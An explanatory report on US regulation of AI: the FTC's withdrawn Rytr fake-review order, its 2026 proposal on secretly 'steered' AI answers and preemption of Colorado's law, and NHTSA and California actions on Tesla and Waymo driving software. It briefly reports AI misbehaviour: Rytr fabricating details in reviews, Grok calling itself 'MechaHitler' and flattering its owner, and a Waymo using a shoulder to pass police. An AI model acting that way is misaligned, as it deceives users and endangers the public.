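The strongest argument for the reversal comes from the law on general-purpose tools. Courts have usually required knowledge before holding a seller responsible for a customer's fraud, and most of Rytr's customers were probably not mass producers of reviews. Even if every customer had paid the full $29 a month, Rytr's revenue implies about 10,900 year-round subscriptions, while only 630 people had ever generated more than 100 reviews. The software trade group SIIA (2024) argued in its comments on the settlement that speculative harm does not meet the Section 5 test. The FTC had the text of some of the reviews, so it could have looked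 for evidence of actual harm by searching for them online or demanding records from the heaviest users. If it did either, it did not mention the results.

The unfairness test covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury as well as those that already have. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the ban because it considered the injury from fake reviews "substantial and foreseeable." The advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising (2024) noted that Rytr's customers did not have to enter anything about their experience with a product. A user who generated 39,200 drafts about replica handbags in a month could not have been expressing honest opinions in all of them. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them. The 2025 order mentions users who generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, although one had generated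 more than 83,000, and its analysis of likely injury does not discuss volume.

The comparison with pencils is also weaker than it looks, because a pencil does not supply facts, as Rytr's software did when it invented the roofer's trade and his two years as a customer. Holyoak treated the user as the author because the user chose the tone and decided whether to edit or post the draft. If the text instead counts as Rytr's own, the company looks more like MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, which supplied the Active Listening sales pitches. No court has decided between these views, because Rytr settled in 2024 and consented to the withdrawal in 2025.

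The 2024 complaint was badly matched to the evidence. Rytr's own records showed a customer with a business email address generating thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. That is at least a plausible basis for arguing that the company had reason to know, which is the test Ferguson proposed, but the FTC never made the argument. The remedy was also too broad. A cap on the number of reviews, or a requirement that users describe their own experience, would have dealt with the mass production of fakes while letting honest reviewers keep using the tool to draft reviews.

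Ferguson's test still allows suits against a toolmaker that knows about its customers' fraud. Its weakness is that a company can make itself harder to charge by not looking at how people use its product, although "reason to know" limits how much willful ignorance helps. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson has taken a harder line where a company's own autonomous agents do the damage.

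The FTC can also pursue the businesses that use fake reviews. About five weeks before the Rytr case, it issued a rule that bans businesses from buying them, including AI-generated ones, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. In the same week that it withdrew the Rytr order, it warned companies about possible violations of that rule, as Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) noted. Cases under the rule reach the people who profit from the deception and can bring penalties for a first offense. But the agency would have to find and prove violations one business at a time, whereas a single order against a toolmaker can cut off hundreds of heavy users at once.

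### Whether other orders followed

Setting aside the Rytr order was the FTC's first action under the AI Action Plan, according to *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. It appears to be the only AI order the agency has reopened. Skadden referred in February 2026 to "previous consent orders" but named only Rytr, and DiResta, surveying the FTC's AI cases in August 2026, also reported no others. Orders against false claims seem safe for now, since the commissioners cited the DoNotPay order in their Rytr decision as an example of proper enforcement.

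The plan's instruction to review investigations may have had a larger effect, but it is much harder to trace. The FTC still finished the inherited Workado and Active Listening cases, but it can drop a confidential investigation without issuing an order to compare with Rytr's. By February 2026, Skadden could find no new FTC action against an AI company over what its product could do, rather than what the company had claimed about it.

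## The FTC's 2026 proposal on steered AI answers and its effect on state laws

The FTC set aside the Rytr order partly to avoid burdening AI innovation. Six months later, it proposed a theory of deception that covers how companies train their models as well as how they advertise them. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on the proposal. The FTC released it on July 1, 2026, and published it in the Federal Register as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

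A policy statement explains how an agency reads a law and plans to enforce it, but it creates no new legal duties. In *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner calls policy statements the least binding tool the FTC has.

### The argument from accuracy

The FTC argues that by marketing AI systems as tools for solving users' problems, companies promise, openly or by implication, that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency cited Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion."

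The FTC next argued that consumers believe the promise, since they ask AI systems about medicine, money, homework and relationships. It also relied on a *Forbes* column about Anthropic research, which reported that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. The FTC concluded that reasonable consumers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.

The FTC therefore considers it probably deceptive for a company to secretly train a model to pursue some other objective, which it calls "steering." Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" when answering factual questions. Steering can be unlawful whatever the motive. Reed Smith noted that the FTC listed profit, a desire to shape public opinion and compliance with state law as possible reasons for unlawful steering.

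The proposal exempts ordinary errors. When a model states something false because of its technical limits, which developers call a hallucination, nobody chose that result. The hypothetical drug chatbot that misses one in five dangerous combinations would not be steering its users, but its headline would still be a false claim.

A company may also pursue any objective it likes if it tells users. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a client note from another law firm, the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, and boilerplate is unlikely to be enough. A line in the terms of service would fail, and a notice that appears only once would probably fail too. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. The FTC gave little guidance on wording.

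The step from advertising to consumer belief is the weakest in the FTC's argument. People may leave an answer unchecked because they are busy, not because they think the developer has no other objectives. In a joint comment, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) pointed out that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data and that companies openly advertise different priorities. Anthropic's slogan puts "safe" beside "accurate," and the two conflict when a user wants accurate instructions for making a poison.

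### A hiring tool in Colorado

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and advertises it as "the most accurate predictor of job performance." Employers in Colorado use the scores to decide whom to interview. The company finds that its software recommends 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, largely because it marks down applicants with employment gaps. To reduce the risk of a discrimination claim, the company retrains the software to ignore those gaps. The recommendation rates move closer together, and the company does not change its advertisement.

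Colorado's current law, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. According to the joint comment, developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. The law does not require anyone to equalize scores, but when someone sues over discrimination under existing state law, it divides fault between the developer and the business. In those suits, a developer can be liable for uses it intended or marketed. The company marketed its software for hiring, so it has a reason to retrain it.

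If employment gaps did help predict performance, the retrained software might be right 76 percent of the time, down from 80. Employers who paid for accuracy would get a slightly less accurate product without being told. Under the FTC's theory, this is deceptive even if the seller retrained the software to comply with Colorado law.

An ordinary deception case might succeed here too, because the company kept advertising "most accurate" after making its product less accurate. The proposal would matter more if the company had never mentioned accuracy. The FTC could then infer a promise of accuracy because the company was selling software to solve a problem.

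The result changes if the original scores were wrong about women. The company might have trained its software on the choices of past managers, who disliked employment gaps for no good reason. Ignoring the gaps would then make the scores more accurate, and the company would have nothing to disclose. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after finding it was biased against women. The National Consumer Law Center argued in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias generally makes AI systems more accurate. Telling the two situations apart requires data on how all applicants, including those not hired, would have performed, and employers rarely have it.

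In the first situation, the company could print a sentence beside each score: "We ignore employment gaps to reduce differences between men and women, which makes scores slightly less accurate." That would probably satisfy the FTC, but it might reduce the company's sales.

### The executive order of December 2025

The FTC wrote the proposal on the president's instructions, after Congress had twice failed to block state AI laws. In 2025, some Republicans first tried to add a ten-year pause on such laws to a major budget bill. They cut it to five years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. In November, President Trump urged Congress to add a federal standard to the annual defense bill or pass one separately. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for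 it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 7 directed the FTC's chair to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when federal law displaces, or preempts, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of those models. The order did not direct the FTC to consider whether federal law preempts such state laws at all.

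*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) noted that the order gave the FTC 90 days, until March 11, 2026. The agency, by then largely under presidential control, was almost four months late. The FTC's announcement (2026) quoted its chair, Andrew Ferguson, as saying the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance in artificial intelligence."

Section 8 of the order asked two presidential advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. The joint commenters saw this as a sign that the order's drafters knew an FTC statement could not preempt those laws.

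Supporters of a national standard object to making companies follow up to fifty sets of rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants Congress to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates." This is an argument for a new statute, which Congress had not passed when the joint commenters filed on July 31, 2026.

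### Whether the FTC can displace a state law

The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that policy statements lack the force of law, so an agency cannot use one to preempt state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can do so by binding regulation if Congress has authorized it.

The joint commenters cited a close precedent. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, adopted a policy statement on internet freedom. Three years later, it tried to enforce those principles against Comcast for interfering with customers' file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any duty Congress had given it. The court wrote that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority."

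The FTC's better argument is that Section 5 itself preempts state law and the policy statement only gives notice of the agency's view. The FTC accepts that its statute has no express preemption clause, so it relies on implied preemption, which courts find when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In the FTC's view, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

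The joint commenters say the FTC has not identified a law that requires deception. The FTC's own disclosure rule also weakens its case, because the hiring-software company could retrain its product, tell employers what it had done and comply with both governments. Obeying both would be impossible only if Colorado prohibited that disclosure, and the Colorado law mostly adds documentation and notice requirements. The FTC would have to argue instead that Colorado is obstructing Congress's purposes.

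It is hard to argue that a general ban on deception preempts state laws. The FTC cited only one case on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the securities of gas pipeline companies. Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over those pipelines, but it has given the FTC no such control over AI. States have also long enforced their own consumer-protection acts alongside Section 5. A court would decide the question for itself and give the FTC's opinion only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

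No court appears to have ruled on the theory. The main lawsuit over Colorado's law, which xAI filed in April 2026 against the original version, concerns the Constitution. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. On April 27, a federal court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law until the state finished writing rules and the court decided the case.

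Colorado's legislature replaced the law the following month. The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that the state had "materially revised" it, but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns." PPC Land reported that the April order also covers legislation amending the law, so it may delay enforcement of the replacement.

Until a court rules on the conflict, a company selling in Colorado faces a greater financial risk from the state than from the FTC. Violations of Colorado's new law can cost up to $20,000 each, so 500 violations could cost $10 million, plus any damages for discrimination. The FTC usually cannot seek penalties for a first offense. Complying with Colorado's law and adding a disclosure would probably be the cheapest way to deal with the conflict.

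### Free speech

Critics' main constitutional objection is that the FTC would be judging speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display and how to display them as protected expression. The joint commenters argued that developers make similar choices when they decide how a model should answer. They compared the proposal to an agency requiring newspapers that promise the truth to carry a disclaimer about their politics.

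In 2004 the FTC declined a similar task when it chose not to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the FTC's chair at the time, Timothy Muris, explained that the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a job the Constitution reserves for the public.

The FTC responds that it objects to the difference between what a company promises and what it sells. This argument works well when the promise is specific. If a developer advertised a chatbot with no political instructions but secretly gave it some, the FTC could prove deception without deciding which political answers were correct. The joint commenters agreed that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to behave differently than advertised.

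The answer works much less well for an implied promise of accuracy. The FTC could compare the hiring software's scores with employees' later performance, but it has no similar way to check a chatbot's answer about whether a tax cut was wise. To show that the developer had steered the model away from accuracy, the agency would have to decide for itself which answer was accurate.

The required disclosure raises a separate problem. Courts usually let the government compel businesses to disclose facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial." A notice that scores ignore employment gaps might qualify, but a company's admission that it put ideology ahead of accuracy probably would not. The joint commenters suggested disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, because the text already exists and the company would not have to describe its motives. The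 prompt would reveal less about steering done in training, which need not appear in it.

### Vagueness

A newly trained language model predicts likely text and is not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Every usable chatbot therefore reflects somebody's choices, and no untouched, accurate version exists to compare it with. The law firm ZwillGen made this criticism in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

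The proposal is hardest to apply to safety training, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon is putting another objective ahead of the user's request. The FTC did not define when such training becomes unlawful steering, and it conceded that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw." Its solution is disclosure, but a company cannot know in advance how prominent its notice must be. Some companies might drop a safeguard to avoid that uncertainty.

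### Political use

The FTC's examples of steering point in one political direction: "historical injustices," "so-called 'equity,'" and a law passed by a Democratic-led state. The agency said its theory applies whatever the motive, so a developer that trained its chatbot to favor conservative views would also be liable. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone on this theory, so that claim is untested.

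The joint commenters doubted that the FTC would be evenhanded. They listed episodes in 2025 in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler," raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and extravagantly praised xAI's owner, Elon Musk. They said that the FTC had never investigated xAI, and they expected it to target Anthropic, which Trump had called a "radical left, woke company." FTC investigations are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot be sure that none took place. xAI also may not have intended all of these results, and the proposal covers only deliberate steering.

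The proposal's origins are better evidence of political purpose. The White House ordered the policy before the FTC had gathered any evidence that steering misled consumers. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that Ferguson had already used the agency's powers to pursue conservative grievances in other cases, including one against a transgender health nonprofit. The joint commenters warned that a later commission could use the same theory against chatbots whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked.

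Some Republicans also worry about official pressure on AI companies. In June 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into changing what their systems produce.

### Public comments and current status

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The Federal Register listed 40 comments in late July, before several of the major groups had filed. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* described opposition from across the political spectrum.

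Civil-rights groups focused on discrimination. The ACLU (2026) objected to holding companies liable for trying to comply with state nondiscrimination laws. The Lawyers' Committee (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal because it rested on "partisan priorities" rather than the agency's own findings. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, contrasted the proposal with the FTC's earlier AI cases, which concerned false claims about products.

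The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, was more sympathetic to the agency's premise. It wrote in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer-protection issue as more Americans get their information through them. One can accept that premise and still reject the FTC's claim about preemption.

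On August 19, Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version or replied to the comments since. According to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the agency released a separate statement in August on disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another.

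## Driver assistance and driverless cars under vehicle-safety law

For about a decade, carmakers have sold software that steers and brakes, and NHTSA, the vehicle-safety agency, has investigated crashes involving such software since 2016. The agency's cases depend on how the software behaves on the road, so a carmaker can have to recall its cars even if it made no promises about the software.

The industry ranks driving systems by how much of the driving they leave to a person. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when the software fails. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so it cannot blame a crash on its own car's inattentive driver, as the maker of a Level 2 car can.

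### From a crash report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation works from owners' complaints, press reports and, since 2021, mandatory crash reports. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes in which a driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

If the reports suggest a pattern, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for data. It can then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which may involve testing vehicles and comparing them with competitors' cars. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this second stage as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. A manufacturer can recall its cars at any point, and usually does so before NHTSA orders a recall. NHTSA must make a formal finding before it can issue an order, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

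Federal law defines a vehicle defect to include a defect in performance as well as in parts and materials, so NHTSA can treat software that fails to brake for a stopped truck as a defect. Courts have also held that manufacturers must allow for ordinary misuse. In a 1975 case about General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels broke when owners overloaded them, a federal appeals court excluded only gross abuse from the definition of a defect. That ruling matters for driver assistance because manufacturers typically argue that the driver ignored the instructions.

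In 2021, Tesla sent its cars an Autopilot update without filing a recall. NHTSA asked whether the company would file one or give a "technical and/or legal basis for declining to do so," according to the trade site Teslarati, which sided with Tesla and called the update a proactive improvement. A company that updates its software without a recall avoids public notice, regular progress reports, and a possible NHTSA investigation into whether the fix worked.

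### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the results. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

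- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as rain.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident.

The investigators concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it, because it was easy to turn on and took over much of the driving, but did too little to make sure they paid attention. They identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

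Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, without accepting NHTSA's analysis. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, all the Teslas in the United States with any version of Autopilot. Tesla sent a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and to reduce confusion about which functions were on. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a trip to a dealer rarely come close to that rate.

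### Whether the fix worked

A recall's completion rate counts installed updates, so it doesn't show whether drivers now pay attention. On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot case, NHTSA opened a new one to evaluate the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the relevant types in cars that already had the update. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. The company had released related updates outside the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

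The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the fix failed, because two million cars will have some crashes in four months with any software, and NHTSA did not estimate how many to expect without the update. The agency's own test is stronger evidence. NHTSA told Tesla that with the driver-facing camera obscured, engineers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This result applies to only one condition, but a driver who wants to defeat the monitoring might well block the camera.

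NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion in the two and a half years since, and almost every affected car has now received a remedy that the agency doubts.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

FSD does more than Autopilot. It follows a route through city streets, turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights while the driver supervises. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an evaluation of how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after four reported crashes.

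Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility was poor and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor conditions or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact.

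Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and started work on an improved detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told investigators that limits in how it stored and labeled data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks the true number of crashes may be higher.

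On March 18, 2026, 17 months into the case, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and the agency had six more incidents to review (NHTSA, 2026). It could give the agency grounds to seek a recall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews.

In the latest known step, a letter of July 2, 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us," which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked about a "direct photon-counting" technique that Tesla told investors had eliminated the glare problem, including which cars have it. Evidence that the technique works would help Tesla on cars that already have it, but would raise the question of why any others do not.

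### Full Self-Driving and traffic law

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate evaluation of cars that broke traffic laws while using FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection against a red light. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes or tried to enter roads the wrong way. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there.

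Tesla says that FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times, and NHTSA accepts that the driver remains legally responsible. Investigators are asking whether the software sometimes acts so suddenly that a driver cannot supervise it. An attentive driver stopped at a red light has no reason to expect the car to pull away. If investigators can show that such a move leaves too little time to react, the usual response that the driver was inattentive fails.

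Progress has been slow, partly because Tesla asked for more time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on December 3, set a deadline of January 19. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for one answer to February 23, after Tesla pointed out that two weeks of the original period overlapped with holidays. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for another answer to April 13, 12 weeks past the original date, because of the volume of data. The agency does not appear to have upgraded or closed the case since.

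### Tesla's reporting and its robotaxis

Both FSD investigations depend on crash reports that Tesla writes. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit to find out why many had arrived late. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA (2025) planned to check whether any reports were still missing.

Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, driverless taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. Tesla certified the cars itself, as manufacturers do. NHTSA opened an audit the day the cars entered service and is examining whether Tesla treated some federal standards as inapplicable, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. According to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active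 school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency knew of no crashes.

Some investigations end without a recall. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed this one in July because it found little demonstrated hazard.

| Tesla investigation | Opened | Vehicles | Crashes counted | Latest known status |
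|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot driver monitoring | 2021 | 2,031,220 | 467 | Recall in December 2023; closed April 2024 |
| Whether that recall worked | April 2024 | 2,031,220 | 20 | No conclusion announced |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3,203,754 | 9 | Engineering analysis; questions sent July 2026 |
| FSD traffic violations | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 14 | Preliminary evaluation |
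| Unexpected braking | 2022 | 695,000 | Not stated | Closed July 2026 |
| Cybercab certification | September 2026 | About 1,000 | Not applicable | Audit open |
| Robotaxis in school zones | October 2026 | About 1,000 | None | Petition under review |

None of the FSD investigations opened since 2024 appears to have produced a recall.

Crash counts need careful interpretation because a record that driver assistance was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reportedly using driver assistance struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas and driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Federal investigators then said that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor, according to Associated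 Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

Redactions make the records harder to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in partly redacted federal filings. Calculating a crash rate also requires the miles Tesla's cars have covered in each driving mode, which nobody outside the company has. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures in July.

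### California's case over the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and state law prohibits them from using misleading advertising. In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." Tesla's website had described a system designed to complete trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, but it also told customers that the features required active supervision.

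The California DMV's case against Tesla was much like an FTC deception case, with Tesla's disclaimer serving as the fine print. An administrative law judge found the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licenses to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla objected that no customer had come forward to complain. That would be a weak defense under the FTC's test, though it is relevant to how much harm the names did.

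In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving." Tesla sued the DMV the same month to overturn the finding.

NHTSA got Tesla to change the software in two million cars nationwide. It also noted in its published analysis of Autopilot that the name suggests the driver is not in control, but it has no general power over advertising. The DMV got Tesla to drop the name, though not to change the software, by threatening a 30-day halt to sales in California, which would have cost Tesla far more than most fines.

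The federal route took 28 months from the first investigation to the recall, and the state route took three years and five months from the accusation to the decision. It is hard to say which did more for safety. If drivers trust the car too much because of its name, the DMV addressed the cause. But most of them will have formed their habits by driving it, and the new label does not change what the car does when they look away.

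Neither case compensated anyone, so injured people had to sue. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 Florida crash in which a car using Autopilot killed a woman.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway bar

Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 over flooded roads, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 more robotaxis over construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway work areas, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

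Waymo's closed-lane problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, when robotaxis drove into an active construction zone. The next day, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder of a highway to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports these figures and Waymo's statement that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

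On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson cited "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide.

The two recalls followed on November 20, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed the police-direction problem with a software update before it filed the notice, and was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. In the meantime, it was keeping the cars off freeways.

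A recall with no permanent fix can still protect people if the company withdraws the dangerous function, and Waymo can do that in every car at once because it owns the fleet. The June recall is more worrying because it addressed freeway construction zones, and the cars were entering them again within five months. Tesla's remedy raised a similar doubt, but Waymo's case is clearer because the same type of incident recurred with no driver to complicate the explanation.

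California could act within two days of the November 9 incidents because driverless cars need a state permit to operate there, and the DMV can restrict that permit. NHTSA issues no such permit. Its recall system depends on establishing a defect, which takes months unless the manufacturer concedes the defect.

Waymo has a strong defense of its overall record. The company says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), it also found that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. If these figures are right, keeping riders out of Waymos puts some of them in more dangerous cars.

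These are the company's own calculations, and they average over all roads, mostly city streets, so they cannot establish that the cars are safe near a road crew at night. Under vehicle-safety law, a car can be defective even if it is no worse than a human driver, because one identifiable failure that poses an unreasonable risk is enough. The bar was a proportionate response because it took the cars out of the situation in which they kept failing and left them on city streets, where Waymo's evidence is best.

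### Staffing and the pace of investigations

In February 2025, NHTSA dismissed about 4 percent of its staff as part of the government-wide cuts led by the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House initiative then run by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Press reports said the office that handles vehicle automation lost three of its about seven people. Later reports said buyouts and early departures would reduce the whole agency from 772 employees to 555, a fall of 28 percent.

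The agency answered criticism of the February dismissals by saying that it had grown by about 30 percent under President Biden and would remain considerably larger than before. That was plausible after a cut of 4 percent but is much less plausible with 555 employees, since a workforce of 772 that had grown by 30 percent would have started at about 594. These figures date from 2025 and leave out any later hiring.

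An ordinary explanation for the automation office's losses is that the dismissals fell on employees in their probationary period. NHTSA had created the office only in 2023, so it had more new staff than most. Musk's position nevertheless made the cuts look like an attack on Tesla's regulator.

The February dismissals may have slowed investigations, but the evidence is limited. The Autopilot case took ten months to move from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis in 2021 and 2022, while the FSD visibility case took 17 months, 13 of them after the dismissals. That is only one comparison, between cases that differ in difficulty, and some delays predate the dismissals. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the defects office was missing its own deadlines, and the investigation of unexpected braking, which began in 2022, had lasted at least two years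 before anyone was dismissed. In the traffic-violation case, some of the delay came from extensions that Tesla requested.

The number of new cases does not show a collapse either. After the cuts, NHTSA opened the traffic-violation investigation, widened the visibility case by about 800,000 vehicles and began auditing the Cybercab on the day it went into service. A staff shortage would more likely show up in investigations the agency never opened or technical questions its staff did not know to ask, and neither leaves a public record.

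The available evidence therefore does not link the staff losses to any particular outcome. The Autopilot inquiry is the most likely case of neglect, because NHTSA had doubts about the fix in April 2024 and has not announced a conclusion since. But the agency also did not finish the inquiry in the eight months it had under the previous administration with its full staff.

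## AI toys and the Consumer Product Safety Commission

NHTSA can treat driving software as a defect because the software moves a car that can hit someone, but the chatbot in an AI toy only talks. A microphone in a stuffed animal or small robot picks up a child's question, a language model, usually on a remote server, writes an answer, and a speaker plays it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) takes the view that it can act against a toy that burns a child but not against most of what a toy might say to a child.

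### What the toys told researchers

Most of the public evidence comes from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published an annual toy-safety report for four decades. Its 2025 report, *Trouble in Toyland*, was its first to test toys with built-in chatbots. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists the four toys, sold for children between 3 and 12: a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot), a teddy bear called Kumma, and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI.

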